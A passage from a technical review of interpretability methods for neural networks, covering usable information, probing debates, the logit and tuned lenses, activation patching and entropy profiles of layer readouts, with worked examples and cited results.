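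### Information that a decoder can use

Mutual information does not reflect this difficulty, because it measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with encrypted messages. Given enough computation, an eavesdropper could break the encryption, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. But any realistic reader can learn the plans only from the plain text. Decryption makes the information usable without adding any information in Shannon's sense.

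To measure the difference, Xu and colleagues restrict the observer to a set of decoders $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear decoders. Each decoder $f$ assigns probabilities $f[z]$ to the answers when it receives the activation $z$, and probabilities $f[\varnothing]$ when it receives nothing. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any decoder in the set can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{f[Z](Y)}\right],\qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{f[\varnothing](Y)}\right].$$

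Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction that the activation makes possible:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid Z).$$

The definition requires that a decoder can always ignore the activation, so usable information is never negative. It is zero if the activation and the answer are independent.

The identity for a decoder's cross-entropy (conditional entropy plus average KL error) links usable information to mutual information. If the set includes a decoder that gives the answers their overall frequencies, then

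$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\to Y)=I(Y;Z)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid Z)\,\|\,f[Z]\big)\big].$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible decoder, it contains the true distribution, so the error term is zero and usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is restricted, a layer can lower the error term and so increase usable information, even if it leaves the mutual information unchanged or reduces it. Usable information can therefore violate the data processing inequality. In the two-token example, the feed-forward block reduces the error of the best linear decoder from 1 bit to zero.

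Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) trains one model on the inputs and another on empty inputs, then compares their average penalties on new examples. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error, which shrinks with more data and grows with the complexity of the decoders. Overfitting can still distort the estimate. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the estimated information had fallen to its lowest level by the tenth pass through the data. Accuracy had declined only slightly by then, because the models became less certain of the right answers well before they started to get them wrong.

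### Which decoders to allow

This result depends on the choice of decoders. After attention, the second vector in the example has no usable information for a linear decoder but 1 bit for a decoder with two hidden neurons. Usable information that rises with depth under linear decoders may stay flat under stronger ones, so a claim that a layer "adds information" is incomplete unless the decoder family is specified.

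Many researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one might learn the task on its own, in which case its success would reveal little about the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed testing for this with control tasks, in which every word gets a random but fixed label. They favoured probes that do much better on the real task than on the control task, since these have little capacity to memorise.

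Pimentel and colleagues, who favour the most powerful probe available, objected that the test penalises memorisation, because the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and that memorisation is part of knowing a language. They argued that mutual information does not distinguish a probe that learns the task from an activation that encodes the answer.

However, they acknowledged an awkward consequence of their position. If BERT produces different vectors for every sentence, a sentence's vectors together contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language, not of BERT. In experiments on eleven languages, they also found that BERT's vectors gave at most a little more information than those of fastText, a much simpler system that gives each word one vector regardless of context. BERT gave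 more information about parts of speech in only five languages, and the gain was always below 9% of the original uncertainty. For the grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12%. They concluded that the field should define how easy information is to extract instead of arguing about the size of probes.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) proposed such a definition in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They considered it arbitrary to restrict the probe, so they limited the number of labelled examples it learns from and traced how the extracted information grows with that number. With few examples of grammatical relations in English, BERT and two related models gave negative information, because probes on their large vectors overfitted and did worse than guessing from the relations' overall frequencies. FastText's vectors gave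 positive information on the same examples. With enough data, the measure approaches the mutual information if the probe can represent the true distribution, and the usable information if it can't.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead limit the observer's computation. They describe an apparent paradox between the data processing inequality and the game-playing system AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength from only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm. They argue that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power. The amount still depends on the observer, so their theory still requires choosing one.

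Methods that intervene on the network, instead of only decoding from it, also need some restriction. One such method swaps parts of the activations between two runs and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. This requires a map from the activations to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if this map can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, they achieved a 100% match with language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

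Linear decoders are especially relevant to transformers because each attention head and feed-forward block begins by multiplying the normalised stream by a matrix. The next block can therefore pick out in its first step any information that a linear decoder can extract. Linear usable information measures what is available to the block in this way, but doesn't show that the block actually uses it.

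Even with a fixed family of decoders, a high score may reflect an easy target. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe's score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input achieve, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input. One example is a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. A linear probe identified whether a square was black, white or empty with 74% accuracy, but a record of who placed each disc, ignoring flips, gives 80%. When the probe had to identify a square as "mine", "theirs" or empty, it reached 99% against a floor of 81%, which is much better evidence that the model tracks the board. For a given network, dataset and target, the floor and ceiling are the same at every layer, so comparisons between layers avoid this problem.

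### Usable information across the layers of language models

Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, used a layer-by-layer measure to detect questions that a passage doesn't answer. They gave Llama 3 and Phi-3 models a passage and a question from three datasets. At each layer, they applied the model's own output matrix to predict the tokens of the question, once with the passage and once without it. The score for layer $\ell$ is the amount by which the passage $C$ lowers the average penalty on the question $Q$:

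$$I_\ell=H_\ell(Q\mid\varnothing)-H_\ell(Q\mid C).$$

The score went up and down from layer to layer, and Kim and colleagues conclude that language models both create and lose usable information between layers. The sum of the scores from all layers separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than several existing measures, including ones based on the entropy of the model's answers.

Their measure differs from usable information in two ways. First, it uses one fixed decoder at each layer instead of finding the best in a family, so a fall may mean only that the output matrix suits that layer less well. With no instructions in the prompt, the totals were around −4 to −5, whereas true usable information cannot be negative. Second, it measures how much the passage helps to predict the wording of the question, not the answer. This may well be related to whether the passage answers the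 question, but it is not the same thing.

Adding up usable information across layers is useful for detection, but the total is not an amount of information, because the same bit is counted again at every layer where it can be decoded. The total's advantage over an earlier method that probes a single layer also varies. The table compares their accuracy on two further datasets and without an instruction in the prompt.

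| Method | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Total over all layers | 74.8% | 55.9% |
| Probe on the last layer | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| Probe on the first layer | 26.1% | 17.0% |

The large gap on SQuAD may come partly from the difference in method as well as the number of layers. On 100 questions from another dataset, QuAC, the average totals for answerable and unanswerable questions were almost identical (0.322 and 0.321) when the prompt included the question "Is this question answerable?"

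A decline in the last layers also appears when the target is the answer itself. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied questions whose answers were in an accompanying passage but could conflict with what the model had learned in training. It measured how well the logit lens predicted the passage's answer at each layer. The measure rose through a range of middle layers and then levelled off or fell. In Llama models, it was generally higher at intermediate layers than at the last one. In one case, the passage's answer, "Google", was the top token at layer 26, but the model's final answer was "Apple".

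Yuan and colleagues then tested whether they could prevent the decline. They used 500 separate examples to choose the layer where intervening helped most, and multiplied the activations there by five. This raised Llama2-7B's score on the CounterFact dataset from 54.3 to 75.0. Almost all of the gain came from questions where the passage conflicted with the model's own knowledge. The score on those questions rose from 42.5 to 69.6, while the score on the others barely changed, from 90.9 to 91.3.

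The experiment shows that the intermediate activations contain the passage's answer in a form that can determine the output, but it is weaker evidence that amplification adds information. Llama models normalise the stream before each block, so multiplying the stream by five leaves the next block's output unchanged but reduces that output's relative weight to a fifth of its usual value. Amplification therefore works much like ignoring part of what the later layers do. Reading the answer from the best intermediate layer gave a score of 70.8, which is most of the same improvement. The later layers appear to shift probability from the passage's answer to one memorised in training, which reduces usable information about the passage's answer without necessarily destroying any mutual information.

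### How much of its own input each layer preserves

Spiridonov and colleagues asked how much of a layer's own input can be recovered from its output. They studied nine convolutional networks that classify photographs. A convolutional layer applies the same set of filters to many small patches of its input, so they sampled one patch from each of 40,000 images and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the layer's output for it. They measured recoverability as $R^2$, the fraction of the patches' variance that the reconstruction explains on 8,000 other images. Xu and colleagues had shown that $R^2$ for linear regression is, apart from a scale factor, a special case of usable information. The decoder reconstructs each layer's own input, so a high score deep in the network doesn't mean the original photograph is recoverable there.

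Among layers whose filters cover more than one location, recoverability in seven of the networks fell from near 1.0 at the start to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the deepest layer. Depth was not the best explanation for this decline, although the decline can look like the progressive compression that the information bottleneck theory describes. Some networks alternate between layers that reduce the number of channels (the values stored at each location) and layers that expand it. In ResNet50, the expanding layers preserved nearly all of their input at every depth.

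A layer's effective compression predicted recoverability more consistently than its depth did. Effective compression is the number of independent directions needed to account for 98% of the variance in the input patches, divided by the number of output channels. When it is below 1, the output has enough channels to represent nearly all the variation in the input, and such layers had recoverability close to 1 at any depth. The rank correlation between effective compression and recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 in the eight networks with enough layers to analyse. Depth was a strong predictor in three networks that repeat one type of layer (−0.79 to −0.97), but its correlation with recoverability was weak and not significant in ResNet50 (−0.28) and MobileNetV2 (−0.18).

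Four layers of ResNet50 make the point clearly, because they have the same input and output sizes.

| Layer, in order of depth | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

To find out how much of this comes from training, the researchers replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones and gave that layer the same input patches. They ran this control on the nine networks and on four more trained on smaller images. In 10 of the 13 networks, the trained layers were on average less recoverable than the random ones, but the differences were small, ranging from −0.10 in AlexNet to +0.04 in a version of ResNet18. Most of the loss therefore occurs even with random filters.

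A small average difference can hide larger effects that cancel out. When Spiridonov and colleagues gave the random filters the directions (singular vectors) of the trained ones, recoverability rose in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying either the relative strengths of those directions or how often each channel was active lowered it in all 13. In ResNet50, these three changes shifted recoverability by +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022 respectively, but the overall difference between trained and random layers was −0.003.

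The scores here also depend on the decoder. In layers with a real bottleneck, larger nonlinear decoders kept recovering more information, so the linear scores are lower bounds. The direction of the difference between trained and random layers was more stable, staying the same in 18 of 20 cases when the researchers switched from the linear decoder to the largest one.

Recoverability can rank layers in the opposite order to mutual information. Spiridonov and colleagues showed this with a simplified model of four ResNet18 layers, with normally distributed patches and noise added to the outputs, in which they could calculate both quantities exactly. In two of the layers, the trained filters preserved less mutual information than random filters but allowed better reconstruction when the noise was low. Reconstruction depends mostly on the directions in which the patches vary a lot, while mutual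 information also depends on the many directions in which they vary only slightly.

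## Reading a prediction from every layer

The amount of usable information in a layer depends on the decoder. Every language model has a built-in decoder, the final normalisation and unembedding, which turns its last residual-stream vector into a next-token prediction. Researchers can also get predictions from earlier layers, either by applying this decoder unchanged or by first training a correction for each layer. With both methods, the predictions partly reflect the decoder, so they are not purely a record of how the model arrives at its output.

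### The logit lens

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. It decodes the residual-stream vector $h^{\ell}$ at one position after layer $\ell$ with the model's final normalisation and its unembedding $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{\ell})=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{\ell})\big).$$

In a model with $L$ layers, the last vector is the current one plus everything that later layers add:

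$$h^{L}=h^{\ell}+\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}F^{k}.$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the logit lens as setting the sum of the remaining layers' updates to zero. The result is the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing. Computing it requires no training, but treating it as the prediction formed so far means assuming that middle layers represent tokens in the same coordinates as the last layer.

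The readouts from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, often made sense. The earliest were sometimes nonsense, the next tended to be words of the right part of speech or register, and later ones were often close to the final output well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, an intermediate readout continued with "oreceptor", and later layers changed this to the correct "oregressive". After a single layer, the readout was already more like the final output than like the input token, although Nostalgebraist had expected early layers to resemble the input.

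The post also gives an example of what the method misses. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the readouts until the last few layers. The model had kept enough information about the first "plasma" to copy it, but almost none of this information was visible in the earlier readouts at the position where the model had to predict the second.

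Nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why the layers might share coordinates. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so leaving it mostly unchanged is easy to learn, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few large ones. Neither guarantees shared coordinates, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same predictions. The logit lens would then give nonsense at every layer except the last.

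### Measuring the path towards the output

Researchers compare a layer's readout either with the true next token or with the model's final output. The four-word vocabulary from the beginning shows why the choice matters. Suppose the true word is *coffee*. An intermediate readout gives *tea* 1/4, *coffee* 1/2, and *water* and *milk* 1/8 each, while the final output gives *tea* 1/2 and *coffee* 1/4.

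| Measure | Intermediate layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy to the true token, *coffee* | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Cross-entropy to the model's final top token, *tea* | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| KL divergence from the final output to the readout | 0.25 bits | 0 bits |
| Rank of the final top token | 2 | 1 |

The later layers have made the prediction worse, but only the first row shows this, because the KL divergence must reach zero and the rank must reach 1 at the last layer even if the final output is wrong. Later layers can make predictions worse in real models too. Belrose and colleagues gave three models from the BLOOM and GPT-Neo families a classification task preceded by incorrectly labelled examples. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one.

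Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, tracked the penalty for a single token, which they call residual cross-entropy. The penalty for token $y$ at layer $\ell$ is $\log\frac{1}{q_{\ell}(y)}$, where $q_{\ell}$ is the logit-lens readout at that layer. They tested GPT-2 XL on 330 English idioms with the last word missing. The median penalty for the true word fell at nearly every layer, whether or not the model's final answer was correct. They take this as support for the hypothesis that each layer performs a step of inference.

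Individual top guesses changed less smoothly. For "pie in the", the readout went through "midst", "pudding", "mouth" and "pie" before it settled on "sky" at layer 38. For "business as", it switched from "well" to "usual" at layer 21, back to "well" at layer 22, and to "usual" for good at layer 23. The steady fall in the median may come from either information arriving at the last position or a better fit to the decoder, and the measure can't separate the two.

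Brothers and colleagues also used the model's own top token as the target, since the true word is unknown in practice. At the last layer, the penalty averaged 0.43 for correct answers and 1.91 for incorrect ones, and a randomly chosen incorrect answer had a higher penalty than a randomly chosen correct one 92% of the time. However, the last-layer penalty is the logarithm of one over the model's highest probability, an ordinary confidence score that needs no readouts from earlier layers. The 92% figure therefore doesn't show that following the prediction through the layers improves on that score.

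### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens worked less well on later models than on GPT-2. In Belrose and colleagues' example text, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

They also found that logit-lens readouts favour certain tokens. They averaged each layer's readout over many texts and computed the KL divergence between this average and the average final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the average outputs of two separate models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, differ by only 0.0068 bits. A reasonable forecaster who expects later evidence to raise a token's probability on average should raise it immediately. Because later layers make such a large and predictable correction, the readouts are not a reasonable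 forecaster's successive estimates.

Belrose and colleagues identify several causes, which together can be called decoder mismatch. Later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, and the final decoder depends on it. A few entries of the stream vary far more than the rest, and these outliers are unevenly distributed across layers. Even without the outliers, the correlations between entries drift with depth and often change sharply at the last layer.

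### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to correct this mismatch. For each layer, they train a $d\times d$ matrix $A_{\ell}$ and a vector $b_{\ell}$, which they call a translator, and apply the logit lens to the result:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(h^{\ell})=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_{\ell}h^{\ell}+b_{\ell}).$$

The language model itself stays fixed. Each translator starts as the identity, which makes it equal to the logit lens, and training then minimises the KL divergence from the model's final output $p$ to the readout:

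$$\min_{A_{\ell},\,b_{\ell}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(h^{\ell})\big)\big].$$

Belrose and colleagues trained the translator to match the model's final output rather than the true next token, so that training would not reward it for learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned. The tuned lens therefore gives the best estimate of the final output that an affine map can make from a given layer. This estimate may differ a lot from what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

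The objective is closely related to usable information. Let $\hat{Y}$ be a token drawn from the final output on input $X$, and let $\mathcal{V}$ contain every decoder that consists of a translator followed by the model's own normalisation and unembedding. The lowest loss that training can reach is then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(\hat{Y}\mid h^{\ell})-H(\hat{Y}\mid X),$$

the uncertainty about the model's choice of token that remains for the best translator, minus the uncertainty that the output itself contains.

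The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and much lower perplexity (two raised to the cross-entropy in bits) in every model that Belrose and colleagues tested. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares how often each lens's top prediction was the correct next token over 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model.

| Readout taken after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (before any layer) | 0.7% | 3.5% |
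| Layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Layer 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The choice of lens can also change where a computation appears to happen. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model completes "best" with "worst". The relevant activity appeared only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but became visible six layers earlier with a tuned lens.

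How well this correction works depends on the model and the input. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that the tuned lens fits early layers worse in models that use the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, such as GPT-Neo-2.7B and Qwen3-4B, than in comparable models with separate matrices. *LatentLens* (2026) tested the tuned lens on image inputs in four pairings of a language model with an image encoder. It gave fewer interpretable readouts than the logit lens in three pairings and slightly more in the fourth.

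To check that the tuned lens relies on features that influence the model's output, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the stream that most influenced the lens's readout. They then removed each direction from the model's activations by setting it to its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that influenced the lens also influenced the model. In a second test, on Pythia-160M, they checked whether such interventions changed the readout and the final output in the same way. Agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens, and weaker at earlier layers for both.

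A lens that predicts the output well can still miss the steps that lead to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compares both lenses with a new one, the Jacobian lens, on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian lens replaces the translator with the effect that a small change in $h^{\ell}$ has on the last layer's vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over many texts. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens showed "red" from well before the middle of the network. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the tuned lens recovered the fewest steps, but it predicted the model's output best at every depth. The Jacobian lens predicted the output worst through most of the network.

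### An additive stream is not a linear one

Researchers often justify lenses by pointing to the architecture. Brothers and colleagues, for example, describe the residual stream as entirely linear and argue that each point along it therefore corresponds to a distribution over tokens. John Hewitt rejects this reasoning in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He agrees that the last vector is the sum of everything the layers have added. But each addition depends on the earlier ones through nonlinear functions, so the sum cannot be used to predict how a change at one layer will affect the output.

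For example, suppose the stream is a single number, $h = 1$, and the next block adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-2)$. The block adds nothing, so the result is 1. If a researcher first adds 2 to the stream, its value becomes 3, the block adds 1, and the result is 4. The output has changed by 3, although the researcher added only 2.

Hewitt also points out that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same sense. Its last activation is a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of one for the last layer and zero for the rest. This doesn't show that a middle layer contains a readable prediction. The architecture does guarantee that the logits are a linear function of the last layer's normalised vector. For any earlier layer, experiments have to show that a lens is reliable. Hewitt accepts that some experiments support such methods, perhaps because residual connections make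 roughly additive solutions easier to learn.

The argument weakens the logit lens more than the tuned lens, whose fitted translator does not assume that the layers share coordinates. But even when the tuned lens's trained map from a layer to the output succeeds, this does not show that the model has a prediction at that layer.

### Frequent tokens in the early layers

This gap matters for an influential account of what early layers do. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that language models "guess, then refine". They suggest that early layers predict common tokens as statistical guesses, and that later layers replace these with tokens that fit the context.

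One study applied published tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B while the models continued passages of English Wikipedia cut off at random points. It grouped each layer's top guess by how common the token is in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up 23–25% of the text, the next 90 make up 16–20%, the next 900 make up 16–21%, and the rest make up 35–40%.

In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of top guesses at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about 33% at the last layer. The final output replaced almost 80% of these early common guesses, and nearly all first-layer guesses outside the 100 most common tokens. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

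Gupta and colleagues explain that early layers have gathered little context and cannot yet use the facts stored in the middle layers, so their best strategy is to rely on overall frequencies. But this reasoning applies at least as well to the decoder. Training directly rewards the decoder for using the first layer to predict the model's output, while it rewards the language model only for its prediction at the last layer.

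Suppose a layer contains nothing that a translator can use. Its readout $q$ is then the same for every input, and if $\bar{p}$ is the average of the final outputs $p$, the training loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar{p})\big]+\mathrm{KL}(\bar{p}\,\|\,q).$$

Only the second part depends on $q$, and it is lowest when $q=\bar{p}$. For example, suppose a model's final output is certain on every prompt, and is *tea* on 40% of prompts, *coffee* on 30%, *water* on 20% and *milk* on 10%. The best readout from an uninformative layer gives the four words these same probabilities every time. Its top guess is therefore always *tea*, and the final output differs from it on 60% of prompts. A researcher would see a common word dominate the early layers and rarer words often replace it later, even though the early activations contained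 no information about the final output.

This seems to be close to what happens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix had hardly changed from the identity. Almost all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the vector $b_{\ell}$, which is the same for every input. When they removed this vector, the two lenses gave nearly identical readouts.

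### Tests of the guess-then-refine account

Gupta and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that the tuned lens itself produces the frequent tokens. One is that the lens does not give common tokens too much probability, because each token's average probability at early layers matches its average in the final output. However, the best constant readout, which gives the average output for every input, would match equally well, so a token can have the right average probability and still be the top guess far too often.

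Their second reply is that all the translators have the same training objective, so a bias in it would affect every layer, yet common tokens dominate only the early layers. This rules out a uniform preference for common tokens, but the translators could still default to common tokens when they have little information, and do so less as later layers supply more.

For the third, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers. This result is hard to interpret. If they scaled down the term for "the" at every position, full training should have lowered its probability even if the activations favoured it, unless training on similar tokens kept it high. If they instead skipped most of the positions where "the" was the predicted token, the final outputs at the remaining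 positions would still give it considerable probability, so it could also survive as a default guess.

With the logit lens, by contrast, the top guesses at early layers come mostly from outside the thousand most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the lens's known failure at early layers. But it also means that if the model stopped after its first layer, it would usually not output a common token. The early guess of a common token appears only when a trained translator decodes the layer.

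Still, the first-layer readout must contain some information about the particular input, because a default guess alone would match the final output less often. "The" makes up 4–5% of the text. If it is over-represented among final guesses to the same degree as the ten most common tokens together, a decoder that always guessed it would agree with the final output about 6% of the time. In Pythia-6.9B, the common first-layer guesses remained the final guess about 20% of the time.

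Much of that information probably comes from the current token. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) looked for small parts of a model that predict the next token from the current one alone. In GPT-2 large and Pythia-160M, the first layer rotated activations noticeably towards representations of the next token. The parameters in these parts were concentrated in the first feed-forward block, but the same was true in a model with random weights, so the rotation is better evidence. Because "the", "of" and commas often follow many different words, real predictions from the current token alone would also favour common tokens.

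The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Gupta and colleagues make. Early layers contain a simple prediction based largely on the current token, but the share of common tokens in the readouts does not measure how much the model guesses. Comparing the tuned lens with a lens that has only the constant vector $b_{\ell}$ would separate the lens's default output from the layer's prediction. Researchers would also have to change the guess and observe what the later layers do to show that those layers refine it rather than compute an answer independently.

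### Patching and the order in which tokens appear

Gupta and colleagues did causally test a different part of their account. They propose that in multiple-choice tasks, the first half of the model brings the valid options to the top of the ranking and the second half chooses among them. To test this with activation patching, they ran a model on a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and copied the vector at the answer position at one layer. They then inserted that vector at the same layer and position while the model answered a general-knowledge question with options A to D.

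When they patched an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered the knowledge question with one of the four letters. When they patched a layer beyond a transition around the middle, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. This test does not use the tuned lens, but the lens predicted that the transition would occur at the average layer where all the valid options first occupy the top ranks. The prediction was accurate for three of the four models but too late for Llama3-8B, where invalid words such as "neutral" stayed among the top candidates.

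The experiment establishes that the vector at the answer position fixes the type of answer from about the middle of the network onwards. If the vector is patched earlier, later layers can still recover the right options by attending to the rest of the prompt. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the vector at the first layer contains a guess of a common token, because an early patch leaves the type of answer unchanged either way. It also doesn't show how the later layers choose between A and B.

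The remaining studies measured how early the model's eventual choice becomes the tuned lens's top guess. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier tokens need fewer layers, but a default towards common tokens would produce the same difference, because "the" would already be on top whenever it was the final choice. They found similar results using the last layer at which a token's rank crosses a threshold, but the same default could explain these too, since a correct default guess would not need to change in later layers.

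This objection applies less to their results on factual answers, since names are rarely among the most common tokens. For correct three-token answers, such as "New York City", the first token became Pythia-6.9B's top-ranked prediction at about layer 27 on average, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. The later tokens are easier to predict because the model already has "New York" in its input when it predicts "City". The order fits the view that more predictable tokens become decodable earlier, but a token decodable at layer 12 may still depend on later layers to keep it ranked first.

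## Entropy profiles: how the set of candidate answers grows and shrinks

Entropy-Lens, a method from Ali and colleagues, tracks the entropy of each layer's readout, which measures how widely the probability is spread across all tokens, not just which token ranks first. Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as the model adding candidates for the next token, and a fall as the model removing them.

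### From readouts to an entropy profile

The method applies the logit lens to the residual stream after every layer, at the position where the model predicts the next token, and computes the entropy $H_\ell$ of each readout. The sequence $(H_1,\dots,H_L)$ is the token's entropy profile. Ali and colleagues then calculate the change at each layer,

$$\Delta H_\ell=H_\ell-H_{\ell-1},$$

and call a positive change expansion and a negative change pruning. Because profiles vary a lot between individual tokens, they have the model generate several tokens and then either average the profiles or join them end to end.

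Exponentiating the entropy converts it into a number of candidates, which is easier to interpret. A distribution with an entropy of $H$ bits is as spread out as one that divides its probability equally among $2^H$ tokens. *Lapras* (2026), which applies the same measure to language models for time series, calls $2^H$ the effective number of candidate tokens. This number is 1 when the readout puts all its probability on one token, and it doubles with each extra bit of entropy.

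The table shows an invented profile for a model with five layers and the four-word vocabulary used earlier. The last column lists the most probable words that together have more than 60% of the probability.

| Layer | tea | coffee | water | milk | Entropy (bits) | Effective number | Top 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.24 | 1.2 | tea |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.75 | 3.4 | tea, coffee |
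| 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 | 4.0 | any three words |
| 4 | 12.5% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 1.75 | 3.4 | coffee, water |
| 5 | 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.24 | 1.2 | coffee |

Entropy rises until layer 3 and then falls, which Ali and colleagues would call expansion followed by pruning. The first and last layers have the same entropy, although the favoured word has changed from *tea* to *coffee*. If layer 2 had replaced *tea* with *coffee* as the only serious candidate in one step, the profile would have shown neither expansion nor pruning.

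### Whether entropy tracks the candidates

This interpretation assumes that entropy changes because the number of plausible candidates changes, and not just because probability moves among unlikely tokens. But entropy can rise even as the number of plausible candidates falls. Suppose *tea* has 70% of the probability and one other token has 30%. If the next layer spreads that 30% evenly over 1,024 tokens, the entropy rises by 3 bits and the effective number of candidates goes from 1.8 to 14.7, although *tea* is now the only token with substantial probability.

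To test the assumption, Ali and colleagues defined the candidates as the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds 60%. They compared the change in entropy at each layer with the change in the size of this set. The rank correlation was 0.74 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.83 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.85 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.88 in Gemma-2-2B. Entropy is therefore a good but imperfect guide to the size of the set. But both measures come from the same readout, so the correlation can't show that later layers select among these tokens.

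The interpretation also assumes that successive layers share many candidates. Otherwise, a fall in entropy could mean that a smaller, unrelated set had replaced the previous one. Ali and colleagues found a high overlap between neighbouring layers in the models they tested. But small changes add up. If each layer kept 80% of the candidates it received, only about 1% of the original ones would be left after 20 layers. The candidates that disappear near the output may therefore include few of those that appeared near the input. Both tests also use the logit lens, so decoder mismatch can affect which tokens count as candidates.

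Ali and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that the profile shows how a model's memorisation of its training data is spread across its layers. They treat the readout entropy at layer $\ell$ as an estimate of how much uncertainty about the data remains given the first $\ell$ layers. This works only if the readout is calibrated, which isn't guaranteed at intermediate layers. For example, a layer that gave high probability to the wrong word would seem to have memorised a great deal.

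### Profiles of model families

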